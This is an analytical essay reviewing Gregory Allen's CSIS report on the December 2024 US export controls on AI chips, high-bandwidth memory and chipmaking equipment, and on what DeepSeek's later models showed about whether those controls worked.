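# Gregory Allen's CSIS analysis of the December 2024 US chip export controls on China

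## What did the December 2024 export controls restrict?

Gregory C. Allen published *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* on 11 December 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, D.C. He was then director of the institute's Wadhwani AI Center and had earlier worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The report covers two rules that the US Commerce Department issued on 2 December, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, to make it harder for China to buy or build the chips used for advanced AI. Allen described the rules and asked how far they would achieve that goal. Because this was the third such package in three years, he also asked whether the first two had held Chinese AI back at all.

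### Why an AI chip needs fast memory

An AI chip of the kind Nvidia sells combines several pieces of silicon in one package. A logic chip does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the numbers it uses. Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can pass to the processor each second. It matters because a modern logic chip can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. If a step takes one millisecond to calculate but its data take ten milliseconds to arrive, the processor sits idle nine tenths of the time, and doubling its speed would barely help. Each AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large data centre may hold 100,000 of them, so, as Allen pointed out, operators at that scale cannot tolerate slow memory.

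HBM is fast because it has many data lines to the processor. Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, a technical brief on one generation of HBM, describes a stack of four or eight memory dies on top of a base die. About 5,000 vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, run through each layer. The stack sits next to the processor on a slab of finely wired silicon, which gives each stack 1,024 data lines. An ordinary circuit board has room for only about 384 lines to a processor. Each HBM2E line runs at a fifth of the speed of a line in GDDR6, a common graphics memory, but the stack moves 410 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a GDDR6 chip.

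Allen cited an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gives the same share. According to AI Frontiers, two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, together control 97% of HBM production.

### What the 2022 and 2023 controls left open

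In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* takes this phrase as the starting point of the policy. The first controls came in October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, began to require licences for powerful AI logic chips, computers containing them and certain machines used to make advanced chips.

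BIS had two main tools. Under a country-wide control, an exporter needs a licence to sell an item to anyone in China. Under an end-use or end-user control, the exporter needs one only if the buyer or its intended use is forbidden. BIS applied country-wide controls to machines that are useful only for advanced chips. For the much larger set of machines that can make both simple and advanced chips, it relied on end-use and end-user controls, which are harder to enforce because they depend on what the exporter knows about the customer.

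In October 2023, BIS changed the performance limits for AI chips, restricted more chipmaking machines, and required licences for chip exports to more countries to make evasion harder. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

Neither round stopped China from buying HBM. Some end-use restrictions applied to it, but Allen judged them too limited to matter. Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's, could therefore design its own processors and buy the memory abroad, most notably from Samsung.

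The second gap was in the definition of advanced memory production. HBM is a stack of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and BIS had counted DRAM as advanced only if its features measured 18 nanometres or less. A factory could therefore make HBM from dies with larger features without meeting the definition. In December 2024 BIS replaced that test with two others, so that DRAM counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the package stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Stacking raises this density even when the individual dies do not improve.

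### The limit on memory

In the longer of the two December rules, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security grades high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by "memory bandwidth density", which is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by package area in square millimetres. Chip designers could easily have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

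The rule has two thresholds, and Allen reported only the higher one:

- Above 2, HBM needs a licence for any buyer in China. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this figure.
- Below 3.3, an exporter can avoid the licence by meeting the conditions of a special exception. At 3.3 or above there is no such exception, and BIS presumes that it will refuse an application if the buyer's headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China.

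According to AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance*, the updated industry standard for HBM2 allows 307 gigabytes per second per stack. On a package of about 100 square millimetres, that is a density of roughly 3.1 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is within the exception. Micron lists its HBM2E stack at 11 by 10 millimetres with a bandwidth of 410 gigabytes per second, so its density of about 3.7 is too high for the exception. Newer memory is far over the limit. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists HBM4 at 2,048 gigabytes per second on a package of 12.4 by 11 millimetres, a density of about 15.

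The HBM2 figure of 3.1 GB/s per square millimetre is the least certain. Allen's source for it, Timothy Prickett Morgan's article *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* in The Next Platform, also gives 3.1, but Morgan was estimating and said the exact areas were unknown. An HBM2 stack running at the full 307 GB/s would exceed the 3.3 threshold if its package were smaller than about 93 square millimetres.

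The exception applies only if the seller is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the seller, which must ship it straight to the plant that will package it. If that plant does not belong to a US or allied company, it must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the memory stacks inside them and must investigate any discrepancy above 1%. The finished chip must also stay below the performance limits for AI chips, so the exception does not cover HBM2 for powerful AI processors.

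The country-wide control covers HBM2 as well as newer memory, so an exporter needs a licence by default unless it meets every condition of the exception. Allen misdescribed the law when he wrote that the control begins at the 3.3 threshold and that older memory can still be sold subject to checks on its use. His account is roughly right as a forecast of which generations would reach China, and officials told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through under strict checks.

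The limit also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Huawei cannot buy the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods that foreigners make with US technology. It covers the two Korean producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, because they make their memory on American machines. Washington had used the same rule in 2020 to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, from manufacturing Huawei's designs.

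### Why the H20 escaped

Nvidia's H20 contained HBM3, well above the limit, but Nvidia could still sell it to China. Allen was right about this but quoted the wrong sentence to explain why the H20 is not covered. He quoted BIS's statement that the control "does include HBM permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit" that serves as a control interface. His quotation matches the BIS text, so he did not accidentally omit a "not".

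The sentence clarifies that an HBM stack counts as memory even though every stack sits on a base die, a logic circuit that connects the memory to the outside. Without this clarification, a seller might have argued that a bare stack already combined memory and logic and so was not really memory. The H20 is exempt under the previous sentence, which excludes packages that combine HBM with a logic chip where "the dominant function" of the package is processing.

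Such a package is instead subject to the limits on AI chips, which BIS left unchanged from October 2023. The main limit is on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 600 × 8 = 4,800 and needs a licence. Lower thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Because the formula doesn't include memory, a processor with modest computing performance and very fast memory could stay below the limits. HBM3 that Huawei could no longer buy separately could therefore still enter China inside an Nvidia product.

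### The limits on chipmaking machines

Withholding memory from China would achieve little if China could still buy the machines to make it. A chip factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, repeating a cycle of steps many times. Deposition machines add a thin film, lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, and etching machines cut the pattern into the material. Other machines implant atoms to change how the silicon conducts electricity, and still others heat, clean and inspect the wafer. According to *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the December package put new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software.

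Some of the equipment controls target high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To connect HBM's stacked dies vertically, a manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into each die, fills them, and later thins the back of the wafer until the filled holes show. BIS placed machines for both the etching and the thinning under country-wide control if they are good enough for mass production. The control covers etching machines that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. It does not cover less capable machines, which makers of simpler chips use.

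Another group of controls covers equipment and software that support lithography. China has never been allowed to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC, its leading maker of advanced logic chips, instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with multipatterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei this way. Each pattern must land within a nanometre or so of its proper place, so BIS restricted the supporting products, including tools that measure alignment, machines that deposit the hard carbon masks used between exposures, and software that splits the patterns. Ordinary factories need many of the same products, so BIS restricted sales only to particular companies and for particular uses, not to China as a whole.

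The December 2024 rules also eased some restrictions. BIS moved seven types of machine off the country-wide list, including the less advanced DUV machines, reasoning that ordinary factories had an established use for them.

### Reaching machines made outside the United States

Chinese factories also buy equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and American equipment makers had moved much of their production abroad. BIS responded with two new foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced machines bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list of equipment bound for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence that is usually refused. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, sixteen companies have this mark, including factories connected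 to Huawei, subsidiaries of SMIC, and the memory maker XMC.

Under both rules, a foreign-made machine falls under US law if it contains even one chip made in a factory that uses US tools, and BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was. Allen called this "a remarkable expansion" because it could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world, including Chinese ones. US officials did not expect Chinese firms to comply. The practical targets were companies that US penalties could hurt, such as an American firm that builds a machine in Malaysia and sells it to a local distributor, which sends it on to China.

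BIS let 33 countries, including allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, regulate their own exports of the most advanced machines. It offered the same exemption to any other country that adopted equivalent controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. The exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from, so ASML could ship from the Netherlands without falling under the new country-wide rule, but not from a plant in Malaysia. Allen thought this would give such firms less reason to move production abroad.

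### Listed companies and the one exception

The second of the two December rules added 140 organisations to the Entity List and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), changed 14 existing entries. Most of the additions were Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and their subsidiaries, which had been buying foreign components to build substitutes for foreign machines.

BIS also gave exporters eight new "red flags" to resolve before a sale. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only simple chips. Another is a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. A third is a factory connected to a building where advanced chips are made, close enough for wafers to pass between them. Many of the controls apply only if an exporter knows, or has reason to know, what the buyer is doing, and an exporter who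 ships after seeing a red flag will find it hard to claim ignorance.

Finally, BIS created a licence exception for "restricted fabrication facilities", meaning listed factories that do not currently make advanced chips. These factories may keep buying equipment for older kinds of chip, except machines on the country-wide list and the supporting equipment described above. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report within 30 days of installation, and confirm every year that the factory is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Only one company, XMC, qualified at the outset. XMC was publicly planning to produce HBM, and Allen considered the exception a serious mistake.

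The rules took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the limits on memory and machines.

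## What did Allen expect the controls to do to Chinese AI?

Allen thought that the earlier controls had already slowed Chinese AI and that the new ones could slow it much more, though less than if Washington had acted sooner. In his CSIS report, he judged the controls by their effect on AI rather than on chips, writing that "Semiconductor export controls are the means; AI is the end." By that standard, the policy can be working even if SMIC makes a better chip than Washington expected, as long as Chinese AI developers have less computing power than they would have had without the controls.

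### Had the earlier controls worked?

Many people thought earlier US export controls had not worked. In 2023 Chinese state media cited a new Huawei phone, with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, as proof. By late 2024 critics could also point to Chinese AI models that were approaching the best in the world.

Allen accepted much of the criticism of the controls. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, before the first Biden controls, and continued to sell them afterwards. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had said the controls would shut that production down. BIS also set the wrong performance limits for AI chips at first, did too little about smuggling, and took too long to stop TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei's shell companies.

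Allen thought the controls had kept production small. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but its output remained in the low tens of thousands, and it was struggling to move to 5 nanometres.

This is reasonable evidence about SMIC but much weaker evidence about AI, because Chinese AI companies did not depend on SMIC in 2024. Ray Wang noted in his December 2024 analysis, *Export Controls and HBM*, that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent still trained their models on Nvidia chips bought before the restrictions. Allen himself reported that TSMC had been mass-producing Huawei's Ascend chips. SMIC's troubles would hold back Chinese AI only once these other supplies ran short. The 2022 and 2023 controls also don't fully explain SMIC's shortfall, because China already lacked EUV machines before then.

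Allen relied on statements from people in the industry to link chip restrictions to Chinese AI progress. He wrote that "leading Chinese AI companies and universities" unambiguously confirmed the link, but he quoted only one such company, DeepSeek, and no university. DeepSeek was by then widely regarded as China's leading developer of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was not the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The other person Allen cited was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who thought that only a lack of computing power kept DeepSeek from matching Western labs.

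Liang's remark is narrower in context. *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's translation of the original July 2024 interview, shows that Liang was answering a question about whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. Asked about innovation, Liang said that China lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, rather than capital. Liang also estimated that Chinese labs needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, or four times as much in total. Export controls did not cause these problems, but the problems do make a chip shortage more harmful.

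Clark had an interest in the matter because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has called for tighter limits on Chinese labs' access to computing power, in *2028 AI Leadership*. Other analysts' agreement also adds little if they relied on the same testimony. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that chip controls still mattered, partly on the grounds that DeepSeek's chief executive had called computing power the company's main obstacle.

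Liang's statement deserves some weight, because the head of an AI lab presumably knows what the lab is short of. But it shows only that DeepSeek wanted more chips, not how much better its models would have been with them.

### Slower than what?

Allen's prediction is hard to test because he was comparing China's progress with the progress it would have made without controls, which nobody can observe. A weak Chinese model wouldn't prove him right, and a strong one doesn't prove him wrong, because China might have built a stronger one without the controls.

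Allen's closest thing to a comparison is SMIC's old production target, but companies often miss their targets for internal reasons. Two weeks before the December report, he said in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that he did not want to suggest "with unwarranted certainty" that export controls would have prevented China's rise in solar panels and electric vehicles. The December report includes no similar caution about AI.

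A full comparison would also count the ways the controls helped China. That month, Rhodium Group called the new rules "potentially far-reaching and hard-hitting" but also a "big bet", because earlier controls had sped up China's campaign to make its own chips. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About How the US Chip Controls Will Impact* (2024) said Chinese manufacturers would turn to local technology despite higher costs and worse performance at first. Brookings' *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips* claimed that scarcity had also pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient ways of training AI.

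Allen called Chinese self-sufficiency the greatest long-term threat, but he blamed it mostly on delay and loopholes, which let China buy the foreign machines it needed to get started. He quoted Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on the danger that controls themselves would create competitors, but did not estimate how large that effect was. His claim that the controls "clearly had an impact" is convincing for SMIC's output, but his evidence cannot establish whether they had slowed Chinese AI overall by December 2024, or by how much.

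### What Allen predicted

Allen's main prediction was that "the greatest potential impacts are actually ahead". A limit on supply hurts more as demand rises, and he expected the computing needs of frontier AI to grow tenfold in the next year. If a Chinese lab's chip supply doubled over that year while a leading American lab's grew tenfold, the Chinese lab's supply relative to the American lab's would fall to a fifth of its starting level.

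The tenfold figure is the only one of Allen's main projections with a deadline, roughly December 2025. His example was the ambition of one company, Elon Musk's xAI, which hoped to expand its Colossus data centre from 100,000 chips to more than a million. The argument also assumes that a lab needs roughly as many chips as the leading labs use in order to match their models.

Allen predicted that without EUV, China "may be stuck" at low yields and low volumes of 7- and 5-nanometre chips for "many more years". The words "may" and "many" make this hard to refute, but one could test it by checking whether any Chinese manufacturer reaches the hundreds of thousands of wafers a month that SMIC had once hoped for, with most of the chips working. More than a year later, TrendForce (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000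 within one or two years.

Allen wrote that "successfully cutting off China" from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be "a devastating blow" to its AI ambitions, but he doubted that the cut-off would succeed. If Huawei keeps making AI chips with stockpiled, smuggled or Chinese memory, the cut-off has failed, and his prediction about a successful one remains untested. A fair test has to establish first that the memory ran out, and then whether production of Huawei's Ascend chips fell as a result.

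Allen expected large-scale HBM smuggling to be hard to prevent. But he thought customers willing to buy a slow Huawei chip with smuggled memory might buy a smuggled Nvidia chip instead. He thought Nvidia's H20, which could still enter China with its foreign memory, would probably outperform Chinese rivals "for the foreseeable future". A week after the new rules, China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, which Allen expected to matter more to the company than the H20's advantage.

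Wang expected China's chip industry to feel the controls' effects in late 2025 or 2026, because Chinese companies had been buying equipment ahead of the rules. Wang put CXMT six to eight years behind the leaders in HBM, because it had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had made since 2016. Wang attributed the gap mainly to underinvestment rather than export controls. HBM had looked like a poor business for years, and Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019. Wang's explanation complicates Allen's prediction, because a ban on foreign HBM gives Chinese memory makers the guaranteed customers they had lacked.

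Allen wrote that smuggling of finished AI chips was "significant and troubling", but that no reporting suggested it was near the scale China would need to keep up with the next generation of data centres. The technology news site The Information had found at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, eight deals of that size would buy about 27,000 chips. That is about a quarter of the number in xAI's Colossus data centre at the time, and less than 3% of the number xAI was planning.

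But another of Allen's figures suggests that the trade may have been much larger. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from Singapore rose from under $1 billion in late 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024, and he suggested that smuggling might explain some of the increase. If a fifth of that $8 billion was for chips that ended up in China, China gained more than 50,000 chips in three months. Smugglers try to avoid publicity, so the lack of reporting is weak support for Allen's conclusion.

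### The weaknesses he saw in the new rules

The largest problem with the controls was delay. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the US was likely to restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese companies were stockpiling it in huge quantities. The limits took full effect only at the end of December. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make HBM in February, shortly after American commentators suggested restricting such equipment.

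Allen was more specific about the stockpile of machines in Jordan Schneider's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast recorded the day the rules were released, than he was in his report. He said that China had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and that ASML's Chinese customers were buying machines faster than they could install them. If so, the limits on new machines might not have their full effect until 2027 or later. Rhodium Group found independent signs of the same rush in Chinese customs data. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of the lithography machines that China imported rose by more than 200%, while the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by only about 20%. China was evidently buying more advanced models. However, Rhodium expected stockpiles of memory to help only briefly, because AI chips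 were moving to newer generations of HBM. It also thought that the stockpiled machines would work less well if the US and its allies stopped servicing them.

CXMT's absence from the Entity List troubled nearly everyone who studied the rules. BIS had forbidden China to buy advanced HBM abroad, but had not listed the company most likely to make it in China. Allen called this "baffling" on the podcast, but in the report nine days later he called the answer "quite simple": CXMT was buying too much equipment for the industry to give up the sales. CXMT had reportedly expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and was aiming for 300,000. Allen also cited an unconfirmed report in DigiTimes Asia, a technology trade publication, that Japan had argued strongly against listing CXMT.

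All this establishes a motive, but doesn't prove that it drove the decision. Rhodium Group offered a less cynical explanation, that BIS was counting on the new limits on etching machines to keep CXMT from making advanced HBM. Allen doubted the limits would be enough. CXMT already had much of the equipment, and Chinese toolmakers were improving faster in etching and deposition than in lithography. The lack of EUV also matters less in memory than in logic, and Micron, a leading memory maker, had managed without it until then.

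Allen objected to the licence exception for XMC because the company could buy machines for simple chips and later use them for HBM. By the time anyone could prove the switch, it would already have the machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis explained on the podcast that this problem is so common because a chip factory buys most of its equipment a year or more before it sells any chips. Allen compared BIS to a court that presumes innocence, and argued that it should act more like an agency that withdraws a security clearance on suspicion alone. He also feared that the industry would press for the same exception for every factory listed in future.

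These complaints had support in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary on 4 December to object to both the factory exception and the treatment of CXMT (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). He saw "no national security justification" for such loopholes and suspected industry influence.

Allen also criticized BIS advisory opinions, letters in which BIS tells a company how the rules apply to a particular case, for instance that a certain Chinese factory does not make advanced chips. Several departments and the intelligence agencies debate the rules, but BIS generally writes the letters alone and rarely publishes them. Industry sources told CSIS that the letters had greatly increased legal sales of equipment to China. Government sources said that BIS was more receptive to exporters than other agencies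 were.

Allen understandably named none of these people, since they were describing confidential decisions, but some of them may have worked for rival companies or agencies with grudges. Readers can check his account of stockpiling against trade data but have almost no way to check what he says about unpublished letters.

### Fast and simple or slow and exact

Allen concluded that "speedy, simple, and frequently updated export controls" would work better than a perfectly designed policy that came too late. The US had shown it could revise its rules about once a year, but Chinese smugglers, lawyers and officials reacted much faster. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo dated the day after the rules came out, China had already retaliated by limiting exports of critical minerals.

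Updates came more often than once a year at the end of Biden's presidency, evidently because the government faced a deadline. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which Allen co-wrote in March 2025, counted four major updates in Biden's last months in office, including two in January.

Moving faster also leaves less time to win agreement, a drawback the report hardly discusses. Allen had explained on the podcast that the rules ran to more than 200 pages and took a year because officials had to satisfy several US agencies, American companies and allied governments. He also said that allies had to take part, because otherwise their companies would sell China whatever American companies could not. Schneider answered that the US should simply impose its rules on Japanese and Dutch companies and threaten them with huge fines. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, writing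 for CSIS the day after Allen's report, thought that success depended on allies adopting similar controls, and that heavy-handed negotiation could drive them away.

Allen did not choose between these positions. He wrote only that waiting for more consultation is itself a policy decision, "and not always the right one". Acting without more consultation is easiest when a measure depends on a single company, as when Washington ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping AI chips to China. It is much harder with chipmaking machines, which come from many companies in several countries.

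## What did DeepSeek's releases show about the controls?

DeepSeek released a language model, V3, within weeks of Allen's report, and a second, R1, on 20 January 2025. V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of test results from SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. R1 was built on V3 and, like OpenAI's o1, was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of both (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could download and run the models. By 27 January its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and that day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's market value by more than $600 billion.

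Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. If a Chinese lab could nearly match the best American models with a few million dollars' worth of computing on second-rate chips, there seemed little point in keeping the best chips from it. Yasir Atalan, a colleague of Allen's, wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 had appeared "contrary to what export controls promised" and at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. He didn't go quite that far, though, because DeepSeek still depended on American hardware and would need a lot of it to serve users around the world.

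### What V3 cost

DeepSeek's paper on V3 reported 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. In his next long report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), Allen defended DeepSeek against the charge of deception because the V3 paper had stated clearly that the figure covered only the model's final training. The figure leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments from which DeepSeek's engineers learned how to do that training, the cost of running the model for users, and the later work on R1. Since it prices chips by the hour, it also doesn't show what DeepSeek spent to buy them.

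That sum was probably much larger. Allen cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis put the companies' total spending on servers at $1.63 billion, nearly 300 times the V3 figure. The estimate is disputed. The H100s are the most sensitive part of it because no Chinese company could legally buy them, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any it had.

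Still, the small figure and the large one can both be right. Ten thousand H800s would complete 2.788 million GPU-hours in under 12 days, about 3% of what they could do in a year. The $5.576 million is useful for judging how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3, but it is a poor guide to how many chips a company needs to develop such a model.

### An old flaw in the rules

Allen attributed much of DeepSeek's success to a mistake in the October 2022 controls. They restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Officials knew that Nvidia might design a chip for China that exceeded just one limit, but they assumed that this would take years and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime.

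US officials didn't know at first that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Chipmakers build in tiny electrical fuses so that they can switch off a defective part and still sell the chip. Nvidia used the fuses to slow the interconnect of its A100, called the result the A800, and made the H800 from the H100 with some minor redesign. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, although not all of that was for AI chips.

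Allen's explanation predates R1's release, as his December report had already counted the badly set limits among BIS's mistakes. Technical evidence also suggests that DeepSeek used the H800. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's design choices suit chips with a slow interconnect. DeepSeek's engineers even wrote some of their code in PTX, a difficult low-level language beneath Nvidia's usual programming tools that few AI developers attempt to use. They would have had little reason to do this if their chips didn't have that limitation. The case is weaker for R1, which some Chinese media reports said DeepSeek had trained on H100s.

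The December 2024 rules could not have affected either model. V3 was out before the limits on memory and chipmaking machines took full effect. The rules also targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips, but DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips it already had.

But Allen's explanation supports the new rules while weakening the case for the old ones. If the H800 was nearly as good as the H100, the 2022 controls barely restricted Chinese labs for their first year. That is hard to reconcile with his confidence in December that the controls had already slowed Chinese AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) was more careful. It argued that the chip controls took full effect in October 2023 and had not yet had a chance to "fully bite", because a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver.

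### Did the restrictions make DeepSeek more efficient?

Allen's March report quoted at length Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who argued that the restrictions had failed and had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation, because companies that could not buy more computing power had to learn to use less. Allen accepted that DeepSeek had concentrated on the kinds of efficiency that help most on an H800, but he had three objections to the rest of Zhang's argument.

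Allen argued that every leading lab was already trying to become more efficient, and had strong financial reasons to. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs were already worth a threefold increase in computing power every year. DeepSeek's results fitted that trend, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with fast computing since before the controls, because its trading depended on it. This is a good argument against the idea that the controls caused all of DeepSeek's efficiency, but it doesn't show that they contributed nothing. The evidence that DeepSeek used H800s is that its methods fit the chip's weakness so well. Allen can't easily accept that evidence and deny that it also suggests the weakness shaped the methods.

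Allen also objected that Zhang had made the wrong comparison. He compared China's progress with how far it would have got without controls, and thought it "entirely possible" that it would already be ahead of the United States. Before the controls, Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American ones and spending nearly as much on data centres. Allen's comparison is the right one, and the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar point when it said that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better work after giving up 90% of its computing power. But nobody knows much about how far China would have got, so Allen's answer is a guess. He quoted Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to his centre, who said of DeepSeek with more computing power, "God knows how capable they would be."

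Allen's last objection was that chips withheld from China went to other buyers, usually American companies, because Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC made for it. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. This is a persuasive explanation of the American lead, but it doesn't address Zhang's point that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. The effect was also smaller than Allen implied. Nvidia kept selling H800s to China for a year and, according to figures elsewhere in his report, shipped about a million H20s there in 2024. Those chips used manufacturing capacity that could have served American buyers.

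Allen added that American labs could copy DeepSeek's methods, which DeepSeek had published in detail, and apply them to far more chips. So even if Zhang was right about where the efficiency came from, those gains would not necessarily have helped China catch up.

### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

Allen saw DeepSeek's difficulties as evidence that the controls were working. He reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and he attributed this to their using H800s instead of H100s. That interpretation is doubtful, because the numbers match those in Liang's July 2024 interview, where Liang blamed Chinese labs' methods rather than their chips. Allen may have had a different interview in mind, but his interpretation also conflicts with his own report. Citing The Information, he wrote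 that the H800 performed so much like the H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the H800 was legal. If a Chinese lab had needed two to four H800s to replace one H100, somebody would surely have smuggled H100s.

The service outages are better evidence. As users poured in after R1's release, DeepSeek's service failed repeatedly and the company stopped accepting new sign-ups, blaming cyberattacks. Allen thought a chip shortage was far more likely, and he was probably right, since running a model for millions of people takes much more computing power than running it for a few thousand. But a sudden rush of users can also overwhelm a company that export controls don't restrict. Allen's report mentioned that OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 for lack of chips.

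DeepSeek could also catch up through distillation, which chip controls do not block. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Allen found the evidence "quite strong", because early versions of DeepSeek's model often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. This is suggestive, but the model could also have picked up the phrase from the web, which by then contained a lot of text from ChatGPT.

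Distillation requires access to a rival's model, but not to its chips. American labs can make it harder, for instance by hiding the reasoning their models write before an answer. They have less control over the spread of ideas. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought DeepSeek had been able to reproduce o1 cheaply because knowledge of which approaches worked and which failed had spread. In late 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited a CNBC report that tighter limits on Nvidia chips, together with efforts to stop distillation, could widen the American lead through 2027.

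### "A year or two"

DeepSeek's releases led Allen to set a limit on what he thought the controls could achieve, which his December 2024 report had not done. In March 2025 he wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a US lead of "more than a year or two", even with extremely aggressive controls. He still expected the controls to have their greatest effects later, as American companies moved to better chips and larger data centres.

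Allen's forecast was cautious. In April he told a House subcommittee, in testimony that CSIS published as *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, that DeepSeek's January models were comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. By that comparison the American lead was already only about half a year, and his forecast would have held even if the lead had quadrupled.

### The gap by December 2026

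It has not quadrupled. The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in 2025, found that its models trailed the best American ones. By November of that year, the best Chinese model came from another company, Moonshot AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. That model also lagged behind the leading US models.

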